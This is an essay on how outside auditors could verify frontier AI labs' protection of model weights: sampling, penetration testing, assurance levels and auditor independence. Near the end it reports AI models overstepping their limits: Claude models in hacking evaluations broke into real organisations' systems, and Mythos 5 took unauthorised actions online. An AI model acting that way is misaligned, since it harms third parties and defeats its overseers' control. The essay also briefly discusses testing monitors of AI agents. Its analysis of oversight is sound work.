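Deliberate hiding is much harder to catch. A dishonest lab could keep a copy of a model with a cloud company it never mentions and withhold the bills. Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger check called "compute accounting", in which the auditor adds up the work done by all the lab's chips and looks for any that nobody can explain. They concede that this is technically difficult, and that in less intensive audits the auditor will probably have to take the lab's word about its computing.

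### Reading documents, sampling records and talking to staff

A lab's written security policies are the easiest evidence to get. They show what the lab intends and can reveal obvious holes, such as a rule that exempts senior researchers. But a lab can write an excellent policy the week before the audit, so the auditor should ask for earlier versions and for a case in which someone refused a request because of the policy. If there are no such cases, the policy probably has little effect.

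*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers audits that a company runs on itself, but its account of evidence also applies to outside auditors. The evidence ranges from organisation charts and policies, through internal reports and interviews, to logs, code and monitoring systems. Technical evidence gives better assurance but does more damage if it leaks.

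Logs and settings show what people and machines did. The auditor should choose a random sample of these records to examine, because a lab that picks the records can pick good ones. A random sample measures sloppiness well. For example, if 59 randomly chosen access approvals are all in order, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all approvals are faulty.

Sampling is a poor way to find a single theft. If one of 100,000 recorded accesses was a thief's, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including it. The auditor should also run an automated search of the complete log for unusual activity, such as one account reading terabytes overnight.

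The log may be incomplete, as Anthropic's records were while its biological weapons filters were off. The auditor can easily look for this kind of gap by opening a protected file, noting the time, and checking whether the log shows the access. RAND says an SL3 lab should keep a read-only reference copy of all software that protects the weights, and often compare the running versions with it. The auditor can run the same comparison.

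Interviews reveal what staff do when a policy gets in their way. For example, an auditor can ask engineers how people get at the weights when the approved tool breaks. If three engineers independently describe the same workaround, the auditor has learned something that no document would have revealed. The lab can spoil the interviews by choosing the interviewees, coaching them or having a manager sit in, so the auditor should pick names from the staff list and meet people alone. Staff can also be sincerely wrong about how a system works, so the auditor should treat what they say as a lead to check.

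### Trying the controls

The auditor can now test individual controls (the SL3 list supplies plenty). For example, it could:

- Log in as an ordinary researcher and try to read the weights.
- Submit a change to sensitive code and try to force it through without a second person's approval.
- Plug an unapproved USB drive into a work computer.
- Send harmless data through a connection that is supposed to be slow, and time it.
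- Open a fake copy of the weights, if the lab keeps one as a trap, and see whether anyone responds. (RAND notes that many experts think such traps don't work.)

Each test gives direct evidence about one control on one day. A lab could cheat by offering a test system that is more secure than the real one, or by tightening its settings for the week of the audit. An honest lab can mislead the auditor by accident if its test system no longer matches the real one. The auditor therefore has to confirm that it is testing the system that holds the real weights, and should repeat a few tests without notice some weeks later.

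### Attacking the live system

Penetration testers look for any way to reach the model weights, while a document review checks whether the lab has taken each measure on a list. Suppose a printer still has its factory password, a contractor's account that should have expired in May is still active, and a backup server accepts connections from both. None of these would make the lab fail an audit by itself, but together they might give an attacker a route to the weights. Brundage and colleagues value penetration testing because testers combine small weaknesses like these and look for failures that nobody expected.

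At SL3, RAND requires that testers be given inside information and an employee's login. This saves them the months that a real gang might spend getting these things, and lets them simulate an attack by a disgruntled employee. RAND also wants testers to attack each of the two independent layers of defence separately, and to treat the failure of either one as a failure of the whole system. To test the second layer, the lab lets the testers past the first. If they only attacked from outside, a strong first layer could hide a broken second one.

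In a threat-led penetration test, the testers imitate a particular attacker against the lab's live systems. Only a handful of people at the lab know about the test, whereas the security team often knows about an ordinary penetration test in advance. Banks already undergo threat-led tests under schemes such as CBEST and TIBER-EU. For the SL3 lab, the testers might copy the tools and habits of a known criminal gang. They then learn whether the defenders notice, how long that takes, and whether anyone on duty overnight has the authority to disconnect a server. An auditor can't learn this reliably from documents, because people behave differently when they think an attack is real.

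A threat-led test can also cover staff and buildings. Testers might phone the help desk pretending to be a locked-out engineer, follow an employee through a door, or leave USB sticks in the car park. RAND gives real examples of such tricks. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed devices that record keystrokes at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, and malware got into the US Defense Department in 2008 through a USB device found in a car park. The testers should not take the real weights, since that would create another copy to protect. The lab can instead have them try to steal a dummy file of the same size, kept behind the same controls.

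The simplest way for a lab to cheat on a security test is to warn its defenders. It can also declare awkward targets off limits, such as executives' laptops or a cloud provider's staff. The auditor should ask who knew about the test and when, and list every exclusion in the report. The law also rules out some tactics. Testers can offer an engineer a fake job, but they can't threaten the engineer's family, as a gang or an intelligence service might, so no lawful test can show how staff would respond to such a threat.

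### What failed attacks prove

If the testers reach the dummy file, the auditor has clear evidence of a weakness, but a failed attempt proves less than most people would guess.

Call the chance that a single attempt succeeds *p*. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with an unbroken run of failures. By convention, that is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

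(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten attempts, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74, so *p* is about 26%. If the true chance of success were higher than that, ten failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. This is the "95% upper bound", and it falls slowly as the testers make more attempts:

| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the chance that one succeeds |
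|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The true chance of success may be far below the bound, but the tests alone can't show that. A real attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had a 9.5% chance of success, the upper bound after 30 failures, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but 30 attempts in one month by one team with one set of tools are variations on a few ideas. If the team doesn't know about a flaw, all 30 attempts will miss it. Three teams with different backgrounds would probably teach the auditor more than one team that tries three times as often.

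Most importantly, *p* is the chance of success for attackers like the testers. Thirty failures by a team that imitates a criminal gang give no upper bound on the chance that an intelligence service would succeed using software flaws the team has never heard of. More attempts by the same team wouldn't help, because the sample would still include no attackers like the intelligence service.

### Why SL4 and SL5 need other evidence

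An auditor could imitate a criminal gang by hiring ten good hackers for a few months. It can't assemble the 100 specialists that SL4 is meant to stop, let alone the 1,000 at SL5, so a lab's claim to meet either level needs evidence that depends less on who does the testing.

One source of evidence is a design review, in which reviewers assume that the attacker has already broken the software and ask what would still stop the theft. If the only cable out of the building physically can't carry more than 5% of the model a year, that limit applies however skilled the attacker is. The reviewers then have to confirm that the cable is the only way out and that nobody has changed the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the lab test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to see whether the chips keep the host computer out of their protected memory and reject unsigned code. Independent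 assessors could run the same tests.

A formal proof can show mathematically that a small piece of software can never do a certain thing, such as release unencrypted weights, whatever input it receives. Testing can't establish this, even if millions of attacks fail. But the proof holds only if its description of the program and the machine it runs on is accurate, and it doesn't cover bribed employees or radio signals that leak from a chip. Formal proofs are most useful for the few programs that separate the weights from the outside world.

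Answering some questions still requires a real attack by people with a state's abilities, which in practice means a government team. Such a team can use flaws that aren't publicly known, and it knows what rival intelligence services have done elsewhere. It may not be willing to explain how it got in, since that would reveal its methods, and if it fails, a better service might still succeed. Even so, it resembles a state attacker much more closely than any commercial firm does. None of these methods is enough alone, and an SL5 claim backed only by penetration tests deserves very little trust.

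### Reporting and rechecking

At the SL3 lab, the auditor now writes a draft. Brundage and colleagues want the company to have a chance to correct factual errors and add evidence, with its responses on the record so readers can see what changed. This is fair, but it also lets the lab try to argue a serious finding down to a minor one. If the lab refused access to something without a good reason, they say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a lab would benefit from hiding its worst system.

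After the lab fixes what it can, the auditor checks the repairs. A closed repair ticket is weak evidence, because someone may have closed it without changing much. The auditor should repeat the original attack and try variations, since a hurried lab may block only the exact route the testers used. It should also check again later, in case an engineer has undone an inconvenient repair. The count of failed attacks restarts after a major change, and three failed attacks on the repaired system lower the upper bound on an attack's chance of success only to 63%.

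### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far readers should trust an auditor's conclusion. They are separate from security levels such as SL3, which describe the attackers that a lab can stop. For example, two auditors could both report that a lab meets SL3, but the report would deserve more trust from one who had access to everything for three years than from one who spent three weeks reading. An audit can also have a high assurance level when it finds that a lab's security is terrible.

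| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model through an interface, some internal documents, a few key staff | The lab's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Extensive documents, samples of logs, past incidents, staff from several departments | The samples are representative and the lab isn't actively deceiving anyone |
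| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and hardware samples | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat |

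Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain, and some of them look low for weight security. Ten testers at $500,000 a year each would cost $1.25 million for three months, which is more than the lowest estimate for an entire AAL-2 audit.

The levels are meant for every kind of AI risk, and most of the tests described for AAL-1 concern how a model behaves, which reveals almost nothing about who can copy its weights. For our lab, an AAL-1 report would mean that an outsider had read the lab's account of its security and found no obvious contradiction. That is better evidence than a press release, but too weak to rely on for anything important.

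The audit described so far is roughly AAL-2. It would catch negligence, basic control failures and policies that nobody follows, but it could miss a hidden copy of the weights or long-running concealment. That seems acceptable for a claim about criminal gangs, since carelessness is the more likely problem.

An AAL-3 auditor could look anywhere and would watch the lab make major decisions, so it should catch most concealment. But when the stakes are very high, Brundage and colleagues wouldn't expect someone who thinks the lab will exploit every opening to rely on such an audit. AAL-4, which is meant for that situation, involves several audit teams that share no dependencies, rewards for whistleblowers, and hardware that proves what it is running. It is modeled on arms treaty verification and could be used, for example, to check an agreement between the United States and China.

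In January 2026, only AAL-1 was ready. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if people invested in ways to protect the labs' secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, again only with significant investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

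An experiment in the summer of 2026 demonstrated technology for AAL-4. AVERI, an auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google the questions. The weights and questions entered a sealed area of Google's computers in encrypted form, and the hardware produced a signed record of the code it was running. An auditor could use the same method to confirm that the servers holding a lab's weights run only approved software. According to MINT Research, the sealed area increased the computing required by less than 5%, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

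In the experiment, an auditor who suspected Google would still have had to trust it, because some of Google's code was closed to inspection and Google's own services signed and verified the record. The experiment also tested only a model that fitted on a single chip, whereas a frontier model needs many.

### How rarely anyone examines the whole company

Very little of this happens today. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025 and found that most focused on models, especially their capabilities. Outsiders seldom examined safeguards across a whole product or how the company governs itself. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety and security culture. As far as they knew, even the pilots with unusually deep access had included only a single staff interview.

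Conventional security auditing is a mature industry, and some leading AI labs hire firms to test their systems or report on them under SOC 2. But Brundage and colleagues judged that outside assessment of AI-specific risks, including how labs protect their model weights, is far less developed. They also estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

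The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but finds that the leading labs' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

### When the findings go out of date

An audit describes the lab as it was at the time. A month later, the lab may have rented a new data centre, doubled the number of people with access, or trained a model that a much stronger attacker would want. Gomez and colleagues note that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three.

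Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. They expect findings about logging, access controls and weight protection to last longer, and findings about who makes decisions to last longest. Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of audits to the subject, with a deep review of the company's general security once or twice a year and quicker checks in between.

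They also want the auditor to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For our lab, the conditions might be that the weights stay at the four sites the auditor visited, that no more than 20 people can copy them, and that the limit on outgoing data stays the same. If the lab adds a fifth site, the finding doesn't cover it until the auditor has inspected it. A serious break-in, a new cloud provider or a much more capable model should also trigger a review. The auditor needn't repeat the whole audit for each review. Doing so would give labs a reason to put off useful changes, including better security.

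Some conditions can change within minutes, so a person who visits twice a year can't monitor them. A lab could send the auditor an automatic feed showing the number of copies of the weights, the accounts that can access them, and the volume of data leaving each site. The feed wouldn't have to include the weights or even the names of the staff. But the lab controls the sensors. A careless engineer might disconnect one, and a dishonest lab might connect it to the wrong system. The auditor should treat any gap in the feed as a warning, and occasionally trigger a harmless event to check that the feed reports it.

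A lab's internal auditors could do much of this daily work, since they have deeper access and can report directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues see them as a complement to outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues don't consider them independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own, so the outside auditor would still have to test their work.

### What the public can learn

Brundage and colleagues want the public summary to give the audit's scope and conclusions in a standard form, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. From 2028, an Illinois law will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, as MINT Research reports. A lab could satisfy such a rule with two bland paragraphs. A more useful summary for our lab might read:

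> From March to June, we examined how the lab protects the weights of its two newest models against criminal gangs and insiders, at every site it disclosed, including cloud providers. We worked at AAL-2 and assumed that the lab was not hiding copies. The lab did not meet SL3 when we arrived. One of our twelve attacks reached a dummy file. The lab has fixed that flaw, and three repeat attacks failed. We now find that it meets SL3. This finding lapses after a year, or sooner if the lab moves the weights to a new site.

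None of this would help an attacker get in, because the auditor would leave out the route that the successful attack took, the software and suppliers involved, the names of people with access, and the behaviour that triggers an alarm. The auditor could publish some figures as limits, such as "a full copy would take more than a year to leave the network". That would give a thief little help, and it would answer a question that is not answered in Anthropic's own reports.

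An auditor can also check material that a lab keeps from the public. For example, an auditor could read the caveats that Anthropic redacted from its August risk report and say whether they change the conclusion. METR has already read the full text of another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

A lab would most like to delete the statement that it did not meet SL3 at first. Companies usually get to fix problems before an auditor publishes, which is sensible, but if the summary gives only the final result, nearly every lab will appear to pass. Customers and officials couldn't tell a lab that was secure all along from one that had serious weaknesses until the audit. Publishing the first result after the repairs would show the difference without alerting attackers to weaknesses they could still exploit.

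Disclosure is harder when a lab can't fix a serious weakness quickly. Announcing the weakness might invite attacks, but keeping it secret would leave everyone who relies on the lab unaware of the risk. The auditor could tell the board and the regulator at once and, without giving a reason, withdraw any public finding that the lab is secure. The withdrawal would hint to attackers that a weakness exists, but the most capable ones are probably already looking for one.

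## What makes an auditor competent, independent and safe to let in?

The auditor in the SL3 example knew where to look, wanted to find problems and kept the lab's secrets. A real auditor may fail at any of these. A lab that wants an easy audit can look for a firm that is inexperienced or eager to please. Even an honest lab has reason to hesitate to let an auditor in, because anyone who knows its defences well enough to judge them also knows a lot about how to get past them.

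### The skills an audit team needs

RAND asks different things of a lab at each security level, so the auditor has to understand different things too:

| Level | Skills the team needs | What the team uses them for |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Penetration testing, AI infrastructure, insider risk, ordinary audit work such as sampling | Finding every copy of the weights, attacking both layers of defence, judging how the lab screens its staff |
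| SL4 | All of these, plus hardware, suppliers, counterintelligence and experience of state operations; some security clearances | Checking the hardware limit on outgoing data, planning for attacks that aren't publicly known |
| SL5 | All of these, plus formal proofs, radio and electrical leaks, and a government attack team; clearances for much of the team | Judging whether isolated networks and sealed devices would survive a top-priority state operation |

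An ordinary security firm is most likely to lack experience with AI infrastructure. A good penetration tester may be able to take over a company's login system but not know that training software regularly saves copies of the partly trained model, or that a busy service may load the weights onto hundreds of machines. Someone who has run these systems would know to ask about those copies from the start.

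Assessing insider risk requires a different background. The auditor has to read vetting files, know what privacy law allows, and judge whether the lab's monitoring would have caught someone like Linwei Ding before he resigned. Unlike most hackers, former counterintelligence officers have done this kind of work.

Governments grant security clearances mostly to their own citizens and for work that a government wants done, and the vetting is slow, so a private firm can't simply buy them. Without clearances, auditors can't hear what intelligence agencies know about rival states' methods, and they would be testing an SL4 lab mainly against attacks that are already public.

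### How few people have them

Chaver, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated that about 120 people have significantly advanced the security of AI infrastructure against extreme risks. Many do it part-time, so together they equal roughly 40 to 60 full-time workers. Chaver called the study relatively shallow. It used a list of organisations and a guess at how many people in each work on relevant projects, and it probably missed independent and unpublished work.

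There could be fewer than 120 potential auditors, or many more. Protecting models from theft is only one of the five problems Chaver counted, and the others include catching AI systems that escape their developer's control. Most of the people in the estimate research or build defences, which is different from auditing them. But not everyone on an audit team needs to be an AI specialist, and conventional penetration testers are far more numerous.

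Suppose an audit takes 15 people three months, or 3.75 person-years. Auditing six labs once a year would then take 22.5 person-years. If specialists from Chaver's group did all the work, it would occupy about half of the field. If they made up a third of the auditors, it would occupy about 15%, which is demanding but possible.

Auditors and AI labs compete to hire the same people. RAND's benchmark for a single SL4 lab is a security team of about 100. Chaver found the worst shortages among mid-career engineers from frontier labs, big cloud companies and national security, and among people who know AI hardware and systems in depth. To hire them, an auditor has to pay more than the labs do or offer something other than money.

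AI could ease the shortage. Three researchers broke into OpenAI in September with help from Claude, and an audit team could likewise use a model to read code, search logs and try attacks. But the strongest models belong to the labs that need auditing. An auditor who relied on Claude to examine Anthropic would have to check that Claude wasn't overlooking Anthropic's mistakes. The auditor would also reveal the investigation to Anthropic as it happened, unless the model ran somewhere the company couldn't see.

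### What the candidates have done

As of early December 2026, no organisation appears to have published an audit, based on full inside access, of how a frontier lab protects its weights. The nearest equivalents come from penetration-testing firms, which attack some labs' systems under contract, and accounting firms, which examine labs' controls for SOC 2 reports. These firms are not known for work on AI safety, but they have audited or tested corporate security, which most of the better-known AI evaluators have not.

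The testing firms know how to break in, but they usually share their results only with the client. Accounting firms are good at sampling records and documenting what they find, and they already work under professional rules on independence, but they would have to hire or subcontract almost all the people with attack skills. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio. Accenture has the staff for large audits, but it also partners with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude.

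RAND wrote the scale that an auditor would use, but Anthropic says RAND made the December ratings from outside. AVERI helped design the proposed audits, but its test of a Google model inside sealed hardware didn't examine Google's defences against theft.

Irregular, a security company, looks well qualified on paper. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND study. The company's best-known work for labs is testing how well models can hack. Chaver describes Irregular as a start-up that aims to build and sell security technology. That work is useful, but it would make Irregular a poor auditor of any lab that bought the technology.

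METR has had the deepest publicly documented inside access to AI labs. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, METR held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, which was much more than the single staff interview in earlier pilots.

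But METR was studying whether AI agents inside the labs might misbehave, and later how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Its three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring was closer to security work, though that monitoring is mainly for AI agents. METR would need different staff to judge whether a human spy could copy the weights.

Government institutes have also concentrated on models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the labs. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including hidden flaws in rival countries' AI systems.

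Signals intelligence agencies such as America's NSA and Britain's GCHQ have no public record of auditing a frontier lab, but they are the only candidates likely to know from experience how an operation at the top of RAND's scale works. They also have a conflict of interest. An agency that found a software flaw during an audit might prefer to keep it secret, because a flaw that threatens the lab may also be useful for spying on somebody else.

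None of these organisations has all the skills for an SL4 audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia, which seems unavoidable here. A sensible team might be led by a penetration-testing firm and include former lab engineers to explain the infrastructure, counterintelligence specialists to assess the staff, and a government team to attempt the attacks that nobody else can.

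### When the lab picks and pays

Most auditors are hired by the organisation they audit. If a lab can choose its auditor and replace it next year, a firm that reports serious weaknesses risks losing a client, while one that reports few may gain others. This can affect the results without any bribery if the auditor gives the client the benefit of the doubt a little too often.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, just over half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding enormous debts. In Germany, EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for about a decade before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. Both auditors had strong financial reasons to keep their clients, but two scandals can't show how often payment distorts an audit.

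Security seals have had the same problem. In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that ControlScan, which sold "Verified Secure" seals to websites, had awarded seals with little or no checking of the sites' security. The seals also displayed the current date, although ControlScan wasn't checking the sites every day. The company settled the charges. Its customers wanted a seal to reassure shoppers, and the seal would have looked the same if the test had been stricter.

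### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that payment matters, and that changing it helps, comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 of these plants. They picked 233 at random for a new system:

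- Chance decided which auditor each plant got.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Other engineers went back to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates such as soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

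These auditors knew how to measure smoke, but many reported numbers that suited the customer. Their reports became more accurate when their pay stopped depending on the customer. The experiment's main limitation is that the changes were made together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

Pooled payment would be the easiest part to copy for AI. Labs could pay into a fund, and whoever runs it could hire and pay the auditors. Random assignment is harder because there are few frontier labs and perhaps even fewer qualified teams. Once the organiser has ruled out teams that used to work for the lab or sell to it, only one team may be left.

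Repeat checks would need the most adaptation, because no instrument measures a lab's security the way a probe measures a chimney's emissions. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests, such as trying to read the weights with an ordinary researcher's access. The overseer could also ask the lab to plant a few harmless weaknesses, without telling the auditor, and count how many the auditor finds. An auditor that misses four out of five has probably missed real weaknesses too.

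### Independence without a fee

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven weeks there, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well by that standard, but an auditor can depend on a lab in other ways.

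Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with some of these ties would have to step aside, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

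METR's conduct is some evidence to the contrary. In May 2026, after reviewing the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR more access. That is encouraging, but it is only one lab's reaction to one unwelcome review. Gyges's point about access is harder to answer, because an evaluator whose reputation depends entirely on seeing inside labs has a lot to lose if a lab shuts it out, whether or not the lab pays it.

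Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that labs can't shop around for a lenient contract. People who move between labs and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at several tiers, with endorsements for specialities. The security of model weights would be an obvious speciality, since someone who is good at testing chatbots may not be good at finding a stolen password.

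A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee them. It would be modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could strip a bad auditor of accreditation. A firm that pleased one lab with a lax audit would therefore risk losing its business with every lab.

Strict cooling-off rules are hard to apply in such a small field. The people who best understand how labs store weights have mostly worked at labs. Banning them from all audits for several years would leave teams that are independent but don't know where to look. Banning them only from auditing a former employer, or a company whose shares they still hold, would remove the worst conflicts of interest while losing less expertise.

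### Government inspectors or private firms

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for government auditors. It compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and officials assess the auditors.

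Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models. They don't call for the same in security audits, which they think private firms under public oversight may do more efficiently, because other industries already have established security auditors.

That seems right for SL3 but more doubtful above it. A list of ways into an AI lab is among the most sensitive kinds of commercial information, an SL5 claim is very expensive to check, and a theft could harm people who have never dealt with the lab. By Stein and colleagues' criteria, audits at the highest levels should be handled more like those for aviation than those for radios. As they acknowledge, however, their study describes who does the auditing in each industry and doesn't measure which arrangement works best, so it offers limited support for either choice.

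Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, including companies and nonprofits, under public oversight, because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, staff and speed. The staffing worry is serious. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits of all kinds, and Chaver found only about 120 people in the whole field of AI infrastructure security.

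Government inspectors can also have conflicts of interest. In June the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable on evidence that the company considered thin. A lab in such a dispute might be reluctant to show its weak points to that government's inspectors. Foreign customers might also not accept an American agency's assessment of an American lab.

Private teams could reasonably handle SL3 audits, with government attackers brought in at SL4 and SL5. The private auditor could report that the government test took place and whether the lab passed, without learning how the attackers got in. The overseer would need a few staff with security clearances to check that the test was serious.

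### The auditor as a way in

An auditor is another supplier whose access attackers could exploit, just as outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. An auditor could be more valuable to attackers than most contractors, because it knows where a lab's defences are weak and may hold such information about several labs.

METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried, but failed, to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. METR deserves credit for publishing this, but a small evaluator in a shared office may be easier to break into than the lab it evaluates.

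Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, mapped these risks with the help of 39 experts. They examined how someone could abuse each of seven kinds of access. All seven carried some risk, even just sending questions to a model. Permission to read a model's internals created a high risk of theft, and permission to change them was the most dangerous overall because an intruder could plant a hidden behaviour. Stolen passwords increased almost all of these risks, as did accounts left open after the job ended.

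The study by Hurel and colleagues concerns people who test models, and a security auditor needs a different mix of access. The auditor can try to steal a dummy file and almost never has to read the real weights, but it does need to get into the computers and networks around them. Hurel and colleagues rate stolen credentials and lingering accounts as high risks for this infrastructure access, and call such access the hardest kind to detect and revoke. They also rate accidental exposure of evaluation results as a high risk, and a security audit's results would include ways to break into the lab's systems.

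Most of the suggested precautions are ordinary good practice. The lab gives auditors only the access the task needs, through accounts that expire automatically, and logs what they do. Both sides screen staff and agree on how to report a breach. The lab should also assess the auditor's own security before granting any access, and can legitimately reject an auditor that fails. An overseer should set that test, to stop labs from using it to exclude their toughest critics.

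Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that auditors, too, examine models in isolated rooms, like those governments use for classified material. A cheaper alternative is a locked-down laptop with no working ports, which lets the auditor read the screen and type but not copy files.

The proposal draws on the leaks of the LLaMA and Mistral models, although neither came from an audit. It leaves open how large the drawbacks would be, including whether such a room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. Rooms like this would protect weights very well, since nobody can memorise a terabyte. They would protect a security audit's findings less well, because anyone can remember that a certain backup server accepts an old password. For that kind of secret, a lab has to rely on vetting auditors, splitting the work so that few of them know the whole attack route, and fixing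 the flaw quickly.

### What the lab may cross out

A lab that gives an auditor wide access will want control over what gets published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

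For readers, this is much better than silent editing. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But the more a lab removes, the more readers have to rely on the auditor's judgement, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Access doesn't always require heavy redaction, though. METR reported that in the pilot with four companies earlier in the year, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

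Security audits will need heavy redaction more often than other audits, because the best evidence of a weakness is a description of how to exploit it. An overseer with the right to read the full report could tell the public whether the redactions were justified. Leaving that decision to the lab would be a mistake, because a company that has to publish the findings may struggle to tell embarrassing ones from dangerous ones.

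### When the test itself causes harm

A mistake in an outside evaluator's test environments led to real break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Irregular had provided environments in which Claude models practised hacking fictional targets. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In three incidents, the earliest in April 2026, the models broke into the systems of real organisations. Neither company noticed until July, when Anthropic discovered the incidents through a review of 141,006 test runs. The tests ran on separate computers with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, so the incidents did not put the company's weights at risk.

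*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a larger search raised the number of affected evaluations to four, all built by the same partner. OpenAI and Meta had incidents with the same cause. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected. When a few firms serve all the leading labs, one firm's mistake can affect several labs, and the same would be true of a small group of security auditors.

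Public bodies make mistakes in this area too. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

Anthropic had spent months tightening its own security before it discovered the incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It now asks outside testers to keep such tests off the internet by default and to confirm the isolation before each test. It also asks them to tell the model exactly what is out of bounds and to use a monitor that stops the run if the model crosses those limits.

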